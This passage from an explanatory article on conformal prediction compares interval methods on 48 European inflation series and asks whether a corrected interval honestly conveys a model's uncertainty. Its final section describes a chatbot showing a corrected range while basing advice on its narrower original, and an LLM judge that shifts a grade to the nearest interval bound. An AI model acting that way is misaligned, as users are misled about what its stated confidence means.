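| Adaptive conformal inference | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 | 4.38 |
| Fully adaptive | 88.3% | 80.8% | 0 | 2.73 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 | 2.19 |
| Oancea's method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 | 3.10 |

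Split conformal prediction's coverage fell 12 points short on average, and on the worst series its intervals missed the true value almost half the time. Adaptive conformal inference removed most of the shortfall with a one-line rule. The strongly adaptive method had the best average rank on the interval score, but its coverage was below 85% on 20 of the 48 series. A user who has promised 90% coverage may reasonably prefer a method with wider intervals and a slightly worse score.

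The 48 series are not 48 independent tests, because inflation rose across Europe at the same time in 2021–23. Oancea found that in Germany and Romania during that period, the fully adaptive method widened its intervals late. Oancea's method widened them sooner because it detected that conditions no longer resembled the earlier data. On simulated series, though, its intervals had the worst average rank of all seven methods, so the extra complexity does not always improve the intervals.

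Adaptive conformal inference also guarantees only average coverage, in this case over past periods. A method that covers 100% of outcomes in calm years and 50% in a crisis can still meet a 90% target if crises take up a fifth of the time. Oancea makes the same point about the theory. Such a method would be least reliable in crises, when forecasts matter most.

### Whether a corrected interval is honest

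The conformal correction happens outside the model and changes neither its weights nor its output, so the user sees a range that the model didn't produce.

A developer can still truthfully and usefully tell users that "ranges made this way contained the truth on about 90% of similar past questions." The correction gives no evidence for the different claim that "the model is 90% sure that the answer is between 30 and 70." The developer should make clear which of the two claims the user is reading, and which past questions count as similar.

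The difference matters when the model goes on to use its estimate. A chatbot might display the corrected range and then recommend a budget based on its original, narrower one. An agent that plans several steps ahead may never apply the correction to its intermediate estimates.

Giving the model the corrected interval does not reliably solve this. Sheng and colleagues showed a judge the conformal interval and asked it to grade the text again. When the first grade was inside the interval, the judge could become more confident in it. When the grade was outside, the judge sometimes kept it, partly because the instructions allowed only whole numbers. When the instructions allowed fractions, the judge often moved to the nearest bound. With a first grade of 4 and an interval from 4.33 to 5, for example, it typically answered 4.33. Making the smallest change that fits the interval suggests that the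 judge treated the interval more as a limit to obey than as evidence about the text.

A corrected interval also reflects any bias in the ratings used to calibrate it. Those ratings are the opinions of a few people. If they mark down a certain style of writing, a 90% interval will still contain their biased rating 90% of the time, so its coverage won't reveal the bias.
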